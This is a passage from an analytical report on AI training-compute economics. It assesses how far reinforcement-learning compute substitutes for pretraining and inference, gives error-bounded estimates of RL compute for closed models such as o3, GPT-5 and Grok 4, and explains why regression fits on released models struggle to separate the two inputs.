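- An increase of that size in training is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute.
- By the square-root rule, 1,000 times more inference compute is worth 1,000², or a million, times more RL compute.

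One GPT-sized step would therefore take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess.

The second link comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI. In a board game, extra inference usually means searching more possible moves, which differs from writing longer reasoning. The last link also squares the second link's number, so the result is very sensitive to it. If a hundredfold increase in training were worth 250 times more inference, the result would fall from a million to about 60,000. At 3,000 times, it would rise to 9 million.

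Another problem is that the exchange rates can be reliably multiplied only if they all apply to the same task, and here one comes from AIME problems and the other partly from games. Mathematical RL raises scores less evenly than pretraining does, so a millionfold increase in RL compute might produce a GPT-sized step in mathematics and much less improvement elsewhere.

The claim also extends the trend far beyond the data. OpenAI's charts cover four tenfold increases in RL compute. At 15.5 points each, six more, or a millionfold increase, would add 93 points, so no single test could show the whole effect. Khatri and colleagues found that a fixed recipe approaches a ceiling, so even a millionfold increase might not be enough. With a better recipe, a much smaller increase could be enough.

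For a single tenfold increase in RL compute, though, Ord's estimate is in line with the chess results of Shen and colleagues. If a million times as much RL compute is worth 100 times as much pretraining, then ten times as much is worth 100^(1/6), or about 2.2 times. The chess models gave multiples between 1.7 and 3.7. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is some reason to believe that ten times as much RL compute is worth roughly two to three times as much pretraining.

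That agreement doesn't make the million-fold estimate reliable. Matching 100 times more pretraining takes about 3,300 times the RL compute at a multiple of 3.7, but nearly 500 million times at 1.7. An analyst could reasonably use Ord's rate to forecast a model with ten times more RL compute than its predecessor, but small errors in the rate compound too quickly for a forecast across a whole generation.

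### Why the slope might be shallow

Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. He makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 conveys up to about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can already predict most of the text, each token still conveys perhaps 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per rollout. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and for an agent working through a million tokens it is a hundred times less. Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what the model could learn, and that some bits are much more useful than others.

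Readers of Ord's work on RL scaling found a gap in this explanation. If RL were less informative than pretraining by a constant factor, the curve would move sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. A shallower slope requires RL to become less informative as training continues. Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer rollouts could be responsible. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of steps, its slope against compute is then half what it would be if rollout length stayed constant.

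On this account, the poor slope partly results from how developers have run RL so far, and they could improve it by limiting rollout length. One reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, whereas Ord's figure is three times as many. The reader's guess would reduce the millionfold increase to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. Neither Ord's figure nor the reader's comes from a controlled experiment.

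Another objection is that an exchange rate between RL and tokens exists only for scores that a model could reach either way. A weaker model levels off at some score however long it thinks, and RL raises that level. Epoch AI makes the same point about long software tasks, some of which earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. Ord agrees and considers this the main benefit of RL. He argues that the developer pays for it twice, once in training and again whenever somebody uses the longer reasoning. His point about costs is sound, but an analyst predicting the next model's best score also needs to know where the curve levels off, which Ord's rule does not estimate.

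### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that where a model can solve a task by thinking longer, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL compute. It suggests that Ord may even underestimate inference, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating many answers and choosing the best. But it finds the evidence on RL thin, because Ord's slopes rest on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper partly answers the complaint about the axis by including a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on it, but the data are still sparse.

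Epoch AI also argues that the slope has probably improved since o3. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, although the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training budget. The argument is plausible, and it weakens any forecast that applies a 2024 slope to a 2026 model. But it doesn't provide a new slope, because no leading developer has published comparable charts for its later models.

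The reply also disputes Ord's treatment of long reasoning as a lasting expense. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses price data from Epoch AI and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, found the same range for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

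The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall, as an example from Epoch AI shows. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

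Comparing token use at the same score helps test the claim that progress comes only from longer thinking, but it can't isolate the effect of RL. If RL alone had reduced the tokens by a factor of 8.6, the square-root rule would imply about 74 times more RL compute. But GPT-5.2 could equally have used fewer tokens because it had a stronger base model or was trained to reason concisely. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. So m, in the formula at the start of this section, can be negative, in which case an estimate that leaves out tokens would understate RL's effect.

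### What another tenfold increase costs

Whether developers will keep increasing RL compute depends partly on how much they already use. If r is RL compute as a share of pretraining compute, then multiplying RL compute by ten multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
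| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, although OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts. He thinks a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggests that the company had already reached the third row, where RL and pretraining use equal compute.

In the original version of his analysis, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase in RL compute before cheap scaling ended. In his paper a month later, he allowed for one or two, from a 10- or 100-fold increase. He estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000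 (Ord rounds this to a million), which he rightly calls infeasible.

A developer can also compare the compute needed for more RL with the compute needed for longer answers. Suppose that RL took r times the model's pretraining compute, and that serving users over the model's lifetime takes S times its pretraining compute. Ten times more RL then adds 9r. By Ord's rule, the developer could get the same gain by having the model write √10 times as many tokens for every question, which adds about 2.2 × S. At r = 0.01, the extra RL adds 0.09 and takes less compute than longer answers if S is more than about 0.04. At r = 1, it adds 9 and takes less only if S is more than about 4, which is possible for a heavily used model. Developers may therefore have good reason to keep increasing RL compute after it has become a large part of training, and an outsider can't assume that they stopped when it matched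 pretraining.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

Inference compute for one question is roughly

C_inf ≈ 2 × N × T × k

where N is the number of active parameters, T the tokens per attempt and k the number of attempts. Each of these can change a score without any change in training.

The token count matters most. The name of a thinking setting is a poor substitute, because a developer can change how many tokens "high" means from one model to the next. The count should include the visible answer as well as the hidden reasoning, since Sonnet 3.7 wrote longer answers even with thinking turned off. Models also divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so the same passage can take more tokens in one model than in another. Even when token counts are equal, models of different sizes can use different amounts of compute.

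No single token budget is right for every comparison. In Ord's Mock AIME figures, Sonnet 3.7 beats Sonnet 3.6 by 4 points when limited to Sonnet 3.6's output length, and by 49 points when it thinks for as long as it can. An analyst who has to choose one budget should use the same one for every model and publish it. A better method is to test each model at several budgets and plot its scores against the logarithm of tokens. The vertical distance between two curves gives the difference in score at equal length, and the horizontal distance gives the saving in tokens at equal score.

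The number of attempts matters nearly as much. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. Comparing that 93% with another model's single-attempt score would attribute to training up to 19 points that came from extra inference.

Tools and selection methods belong in the same record. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function. Choosing them at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. A tool for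 running code can replace pages of written calculation with a short program, and the program's computing time doesn't appear in the token count.

An equal token budget may be too strict for long tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens simply because the task is bigger, as when it writes a whole program instead of fixing one line. The essay proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, and counting only a rise in that fraction as inference scaling. Its graphs use invented data, so they don't show how large the effect is. An analyst comparing models on tasks that take a person several hours could use this method by setting each budget at the same fraction of the human cost.

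## Estimating what developers do not report

An outsider with access to a model can count the tokens it generates when it answers, and so can hold inference compute fixed, but only the developer can count the tokens the model generated during reinforcement learning (RL). Some developers of open models have published enough to calculate C_RL, but analysts have to estimate it for the leading closed models.

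### Four methods and their errors

The table lists the available methods and their approximate errors. An error of "2 times" means the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to double it.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware time | Chip-hours, chip type, precision, utilization | About 2 times if the developer reports chip-hours, 3 times or more if not |
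| Token count | Active parameters, number of rollouts, average length | 2 to 3 times with published settings, 10 times or more with a guessed token total |
| Anchor | A ratio such as "ten times o1" and the RL compute of a comparable model | 5 to 10 times |
| Upper bound | The developer's total chips or spending | Often hundreds of times too high |

When a developer publishes no chip-hours, the hardware method can give a wide range, as it does for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low values gives 86 million GPU-hours, and multiplying the high values gives 396 million. At 30% utilization, that is between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has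 GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the whole range.

That example concerns pretraining, where utilization is fairly well understood. Utilization in RL is much less certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The middle of the lower range is about a third of the middle of the higher one, so the choice of range changes any compute estimate based on GPU-hours by a factor of about three.

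Counting tokens doesn't help much with a closed model. Outsiders can roughly infer its size from its price and speed, but not how many rollouts the developer generated. Even for DeepSeek's R1, whose size and algorithm were public, Epoch AI's guess at the number of tokens was probably at least ten times too high.

The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database allow for errors of this size. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the true value should, nine times out of ten, lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. The speculative range is almost a thousandfold from end to end, or about three of the four orders of magnitude covered by OpenAI's chart of RL compute for o1 and o3.

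Another method estimates an ordinary language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a sigmoid relating compute to score on each benchmark, reads off the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, although the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the length of their reasoning, and its list gives no compute figure for o1 or o3. It also tells users of its database to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmark scores against compute, since the estimates are themselves derived from benchmark scores.

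### Anchoring o3

The best-known anchored estimate is for OpenAI's o3, which used ten times as much training compute as o1, according to the company's chart. An analyst who knew o1's RL compute could multiply it by ten to get o3's.

This works only if the axis shows RL compute, and OpenAI's presenters didn't say that it does. Epoch AI has a good argument that it does. The chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% on the AIME with 10,000 times less compute than o3. If the axis showed total compute, a model with so little training would hardly be able to do the problems at all. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from barely pretrained models, which makes little sense.

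Analysts have to estimate o1's reinforcement-learning (RL) compute from open models with similar scores. Epoch AI pointed to R1, with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with about 1 × 10²³. Both figures now look too high. Each model's RL took about 140,000 GPU-hours, which comes to between 2.5 × 10²² and 1 × 10²³ FLOP at 5–20% utilization.

| Anchor for o1 | RL compute of the anchor (FLOP) | Implied RL compute of o3 (FLOP) |
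|---|---|---|
| R1, from a guessed token count | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at 30% utilization | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Either model, from GPU-hours at 5–20% | 2.5 × 10²² to 1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ to 1 × 10²⁴ |

The original anchors give 1–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3, and the corrected ones give a range that tops out at 1 × 10²⁴. The estimates differ only because the anchors changed. An anchored estimate is only as good as the figure for its anchor, and nobody could correct the figure for R1 until DeepSeek published its GPU-hours.

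Even with a more accurate anchor, the estimate would still assume that o1 resembled these models in RL compute as well as in scores. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably larger than R1, because OpenAI's costs for running it were much higher. If o1 had three times the active parameters and used the same number of tokens, it would have used three times the compute. One developer may also have been more efficient than the other, but it isn't clear which. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to economize, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

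Llama-Nemotron Ultra is the weaker of the two reference points for estimating o1's RL compute, because Nvidia trained it partly on R1's reasoning. OpenAI released the first reasoning model and may have had to find good reasoning from scratch, in which case o1's RL compute could be well above Nvidia's figure.

The factor of ten is ambiguous too, because OpenAI hasn't said how it measured compute. If o3's RL ran at twice the utilization of o1's, ten times the GPU-hours would be twenty times the FLOP.

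An analyst can combine these uncertainties by expressing each as a factor and, if they are independent, adding the squares of the factors' logarithms. The factors might be 2 for the anchor's utilization, 5 for the difference between o1 and the anchor, and 2 for the meaning of "ten times". The last two are judgments, not measurements.

√(0.30² + 0.70² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.82, and 10^0.82 ≈ 6.6

The middle of the corrected range is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate for o3 runs from about 8 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In Epoch AI's terms, this estimate would be "likely." It is precise enough to show that o3's RL used little compute compared with the largest pretraining runs of its time, but it gives little indication of whether that was 1% or 10% of the compute used for o3's own pretraining.

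Two other pieces of evidence fit this range but don't narrow it much. To estimate OpenAI's spending for 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the RL for each model in the o1 and o3 series took 1% to 30% of the compute of its base model, presumed to be GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the RL for a model based on it took between 4 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all developers were spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. At $2 per GPU-hour and 10% utilization, $1 million buys about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. But Epoch AI wasn't sure that Amodei had any particular model in mind, and he was presumably guessing about other companies' training.

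### GPT-5 and the problem with totals

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the published evidence is mostly about total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got more from scaling post-training, which includes RL, on a smaller model. Before reasoning models appeared, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

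This explanation is plausible and implies which of the two totals is larger, but it doesn't give GPT-5's RL compute. An analyst can estimate that by adding one more assumption to the o3 estimates. Ord suggests, based on token use, that GPT-5 may have had ten times o3's RL compute. Multiplying the o3 figures by ten gives 1–6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 with the original anchors and 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the corrected ones.

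Suppose GPT-5's pretraining took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range that Epoch AI uses for GPT-4o. Its RL could then be anything from a little under 10% of pretraining to 200%. At the two ends of that range, the figures are:

| RL as a share of pretraining | RL compute (FLOP) | Total training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 200% | 6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| High value divided by low value | 20 | 2.7 |

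The midpoint of the range for total compute, on a logarithmic scale, is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of the range is 2.7 times the bottom, which seems reasonably narrow for a closed model, but only because pretraining makes up a large part of the total. The same uncertainty leaves RL compute uncertain by a factor of 20. In general, if the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute lies between r₁ and r₂, the total varies by a factor of (1 + r₂)/(1 + r₁) and RL compute by a factor of r₂/r₁. Epoch AI's assumption of 1–30% for the o-series leaves the total uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and RL compute by a factor of 30.

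Even an exact figure for total training compute would leave RL compute uncertain, because it wouldn't show how the developer divided the total. Suppose OpenAI announced that GPT-5 took exactly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL would account for 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it used 10% as much compute as pretraining, and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used 200% as much, which is still a more than sevenfold range.

Epoch AI's ranking of the two models rules out the upper end under one estimate of GPT-4.5's compute but not under another. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 took less, GPT-5's RL could have taken at most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 113% of the assumed pretraining compute. With the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, that limit rises to between 6 × 10²⁵ and about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ranking excludes none of the upper end.

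### Grok 4 and equal compute

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the strongest early claim about the size of an RL run. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute used previously. The page includes a chart of accuracy against compute, but the compute axis has no units. The chart from the launch event that Ord read as showing equal RL and pretraining compute has the same drawback for an outsider, since it doesn't settle whether the bars represent GPU-hours or FLOP.

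Denain and Wu give utilization ranges of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. If both ran for equal hours, RL could have performed between one seventh and four thirds as much arithmetic as pretraining. The middle values of these ranges give a ratio of 0.4 to 0.5.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It started from what it knew of the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had increased training since. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and doesn't divide the hours between pretraining and RL. If an analyst takes the claim of equality to mean hours, RL gets 123 million of them:

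123 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the claim refers to FLOP, RL accounts for half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives as Grok 4's total, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, the two readings span more than a factor of ten, even before accounting for any error in the hours or the total.

Those two published figures are also hard to reconcile. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have to average about 56% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's usual range for large training runs is 30–50%, and the average should be lower still with half the hours going to RL. xAI may have done some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or the two estimates may rest on different assumptions.

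Subtracting estimated pretraining compute from estimated total compute is also nearly worthless as a measure of RL compute, because a small error in either estimate can greatly change the difference. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining used about as much, its rounded total of 5 × 10²⁶ leaves only 4 × 10²⁵ for RL, less than a tenth of pretraining. If that total were 10% higher, the remainder would be 9 × 10²⁵, and if it were 10% lower, Grok 4's total would be smaller than the figure for Grok 3.

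R&D World reported that, at the launch, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. xAI's rivals don't publish such figures, so he was presumably estimating too. xAI also said new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient, so an analyst can't tell whether "ten times more compute" refers to the arithmetic performed or includes part of that improvement.

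### What developers have disclosed

An absolute disclosure lets an outsider calculate FLOP without knowing about another model. A relative disclosure gives a ratio to another quantity, and a chart may show only the shape of a curve.

| Model | What the developer disclosed about RL | Kind | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPU-hours; for R1-Zero also steps, batch size and length limits | Absolute | Average rollout length, utilization |
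| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | Absolute | Utilization |
| o3 | A point at ten times o1's compute | Chart, giving a ratio | o1's compute, the unit |
| Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale", over ten times more than before | Relative, with a chart | The unit, the earlier amount |
| Composer 1.5 | RL scaled 20 times over Composer 1; post-training above pretraining | Relative | The base model and its compute |
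| Muse Spark | Accuracy against training steps | Chart | Compute per step |

*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the announcement of a coding model from the code editor company Cursor, is unusually specific about training compute for a commercial model. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and says that post-training used more compute than pretraining that model had.

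Cursor's statement sets a minimum for post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute, but outsiders can't convert that share to FLOP because Cursor didn't name the base model. If the base model took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, post-training would have exceeded 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training can also include supervised fine-tuning, so the statement doesn't quite establish that RL alone exceeded pretraining. If nearly all the post-training compute went to RL, Composer 1 had already received RL compute equal to at least about 5% of pretraining compute.

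The ratio alone is enough to estimate how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A factor of 20 is 1.3 tenfold steps, so the gain per step is the difference in score between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 divided by 1.3. But this calculation would attribute to RL compute the effects of everything else that Cursor changed between the two models, such as any new training data, and of any difference in how long they think. Cursor did train Composer 1.5 to think longer on hard problems and to summarize its own work when it runs out of context.

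Cursor was later more open about its base model. It built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so outsiders know the starting point. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but has announced only that it uses "10x more total compute". That figure combines pretraining and RL, so it is less useful for measuring RL than the statement about Composer 1.5.

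When o3 was new, Epoch AI predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of about four times a year. The claims about Grok 4 and Cursor's Composer 1.5 fit the first half of that prediction, though Composer's RL compute may have easily exceeded its pretraining compute if the base model was small. These claims don't cover OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and a developer is more likely to publish its ratio of RL to pretraining compute when the ratio is impressive.

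### Bounds from spending and capacity

When a developer discloses nothing about a run, an analyst can still estimate its maximum size from the resources the developer had. Information about those resources is often easier to find, because investors, journalists and stock exchanges want to know what AI companies spend.

RL compute ≤ (budget / price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

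Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If all of that had gone to RL, on H100s that cost $2 per hour and ran at 20% of their peak speed, it would have paid for 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is 300 times the highest of the anchored estimates for o3 and more than 3,000 times the middle of the corrected range.

The bound is so loose because companies spend most of the budget on work other than the final run that produces the released model, including smaller-scale experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total research spending at three companies, using stock-market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

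| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Applying OpenAI's share reduces the bound to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still about 30 times the highest estimate for o3. This bound corresponds to $480 million, which covered several models, including pretraining. GPT-4.5 alone would have cost between $170 million and $790 million at $2 per GPU-hour, using the range of GPU-hours given above, so it may have taken most of the money. Estimating o3's RL compute from this total would require subtracting the cost of every other model, and the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost is larger than the amount left over.

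The shares are also uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs' share of spending falls to about 12%. The shares are also based on dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

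Estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, don't provide a ratio that an analyst could safely apply to a fourth. An analyst might expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for training.

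The share of research compute that goes to the final training run can also change within one company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but the final run for GPT-5 probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. An estimate that scaled the final run with the budget would have shown an increase when there was probably a decrease.

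An upper bound can still rule out extreme claims. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If all of them were equivalent to H100s and ran only RL for 90 days at 20% utilization, they would have performed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under those assumptions, OpenAI could not have completed an RL run of 10²⁷ FLOP in those three months.

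### Closed models of 2026

The same calculation gives much higher limits for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts, into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. It gives rougher figures of at least 1 million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Ninety days of RL on everything each company had would come to:

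- about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI
- at least 1.6 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic
- about 1 × 10²⁷ for xAI

All three companies also had to serve users and run experiments on these chips, so the actual runs were probably far smaller. But the figures aren't strict limits for the whole of 2026, because capacity kept growing during the year and a run can last longer than 90 days. An analyst can't confidently set such limits for Google and Meta, because both split their chips between frontier models and other work, such as recommending content, and Google also rents many of its chips to cloud customers.

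Estimates of actual training compute have not kept up. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, then a year old. In a note to its analysis of computing capacity, Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. The ten newest entries in its *Data Insights*, dated from September to November 2026, cover chip sales, smuggling, opinion polls and benchmark results, but none is about the training compute of a closed 2026 model. One entry gives Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can therefore compare these models on capability, but they have no comparable figure for the compute used to train them.

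Someone else may have made a private or less prominent estimate. Composer 1.5, a closed model from 2026, has a published ratio, but Cursor presented it as a balance between speed and intelligence, not as the most capable model available.

Extrapolating from older models is unreliable because the growth rate is uncertain. A tenfold increase every four months compounds to a thousandfold in a year, which would take the middle estimate for o3 from 5 × 10²³ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁶ one year later. A tenfold increase every eight months would take it to only 1.6 × 10²⁵. Both rates are compatible with what developers have disclosed, and both results are below the capacity limits of all three companies.

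## Fitting the two-dimensional curve from released models

Suppose an analyst has a score for each of a developer's models, measured at a common token budget, and has somehow estimated each model's pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning (RL) compute. The analyst can then fit the simplest two-input curve, with an error term added, by linear regression:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C_pre) + c × log₁₀(C_RL) + error

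The error term covers everything else that affects a score. Analysts usually fit a, b and c by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. A successful fit would give a surface, with a predicted score for every combination of the two kinds of compute.

### When both inputs grow together

Take three hypothetical releases from one developer:

| Release | log₁₀ of pretraining compute | log₁₀ of RL compute | Score |
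|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 22 | 100 |
| Second | 25.5 | 23 | 105.5 |
| Third | 26 | 24 | 111 |

Each release has about three times the pretraining compute of the one before, ten times the RL compute and 5.5 more points. Any slopes that satisfy 0.5 × b + c = 5.5 therefore fit the three scores perfectly. Here are three such pairs, with their predictions for a fourth release:

| b | c | Same growth pattern (26.5, 25) | Pretraining unchanged (26, 25) | Pretraining halved (25.7, 25) |
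|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 116.5 | 114 | 112.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 116.5 | 111 | 107.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 116.5 | 116 | 115.7 |

All three pairs of slopes give the same forecast if the developer keeps raising both inputs in the old proportions. Their forecasts differ when the proportions change, which is why the analyst needed two inputs. A release that changed the proportions would help a great deal in choosing between the pairs. If the developer halved its pretraining compute and still raised RL compute tenfold, that model's score would show which slopes were roughly right, provided nothing else had changed. More accurate scores for the first three releases wouldn't help, and neither would more releases in the old proportions.

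Real releases never fall exactly on a line, so least squares will always produce an answer. Its margin of error depends on how closely the two inputs move together:

standard error of c ≈ σ / (s × √(n × (1 − ρ²)))

Here σ is the typical distance of a score from the true surface, s is the spread of log RL compute, n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. With σ = 2 points, s = 1 and ten models, the results are:

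| Correlation (ρ) | Standard error of c, in points | Models needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | about 100 |
| 0.99 | 4.5 | about 500 |

If the true value of c is 3 and the standard error is 2, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −1 to 7.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers increased inference compute, used more RL and had their models write out reasoning tokens within the same few months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. If RL compute caused the whole 8-point difference and grew tenfold every four months, c would be 2.7 points. If it grew tenfold every eight months, c would be 5.3. If longer thinking caused half the difference, both figures would halve. The trend is well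 measured, but it's compatible with very different values of c.

### Missing and mismeasured RL compute

An analyst without RL figures might simply leave them out. The fitted slope for pretraining compute then becomes

b + c × δ

where δ is the number of tenfold steps by which RL compute rises for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In the three-release example δ is 2, so the one-input fit gives a slope of 11 whichever pair of slopes is correct.

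This one-input slope works until δ changes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that the growth of RL compute would slow to that of total training compute, which would lower δ. Suppose the true slopes are 5 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute and 3 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, δ is about 5 and the one-input slope is about 20. If RL compute then slows to fourfold a year while pretraining compute keeps growing at the same rate, δ falls to 1 and the slope to 8. An analyst still using the old slope would predict a gain of 12 points in the next year, but the actual gain would be about 5.

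The fitted slope can even have the wrong sign. If a developer halves pretraining compute and raises RL compute tenfold, the same true slopes give a net gain of 1.5 points. A fit to those two models on pretraining compute alone would imply that more pretraining makes models worse.

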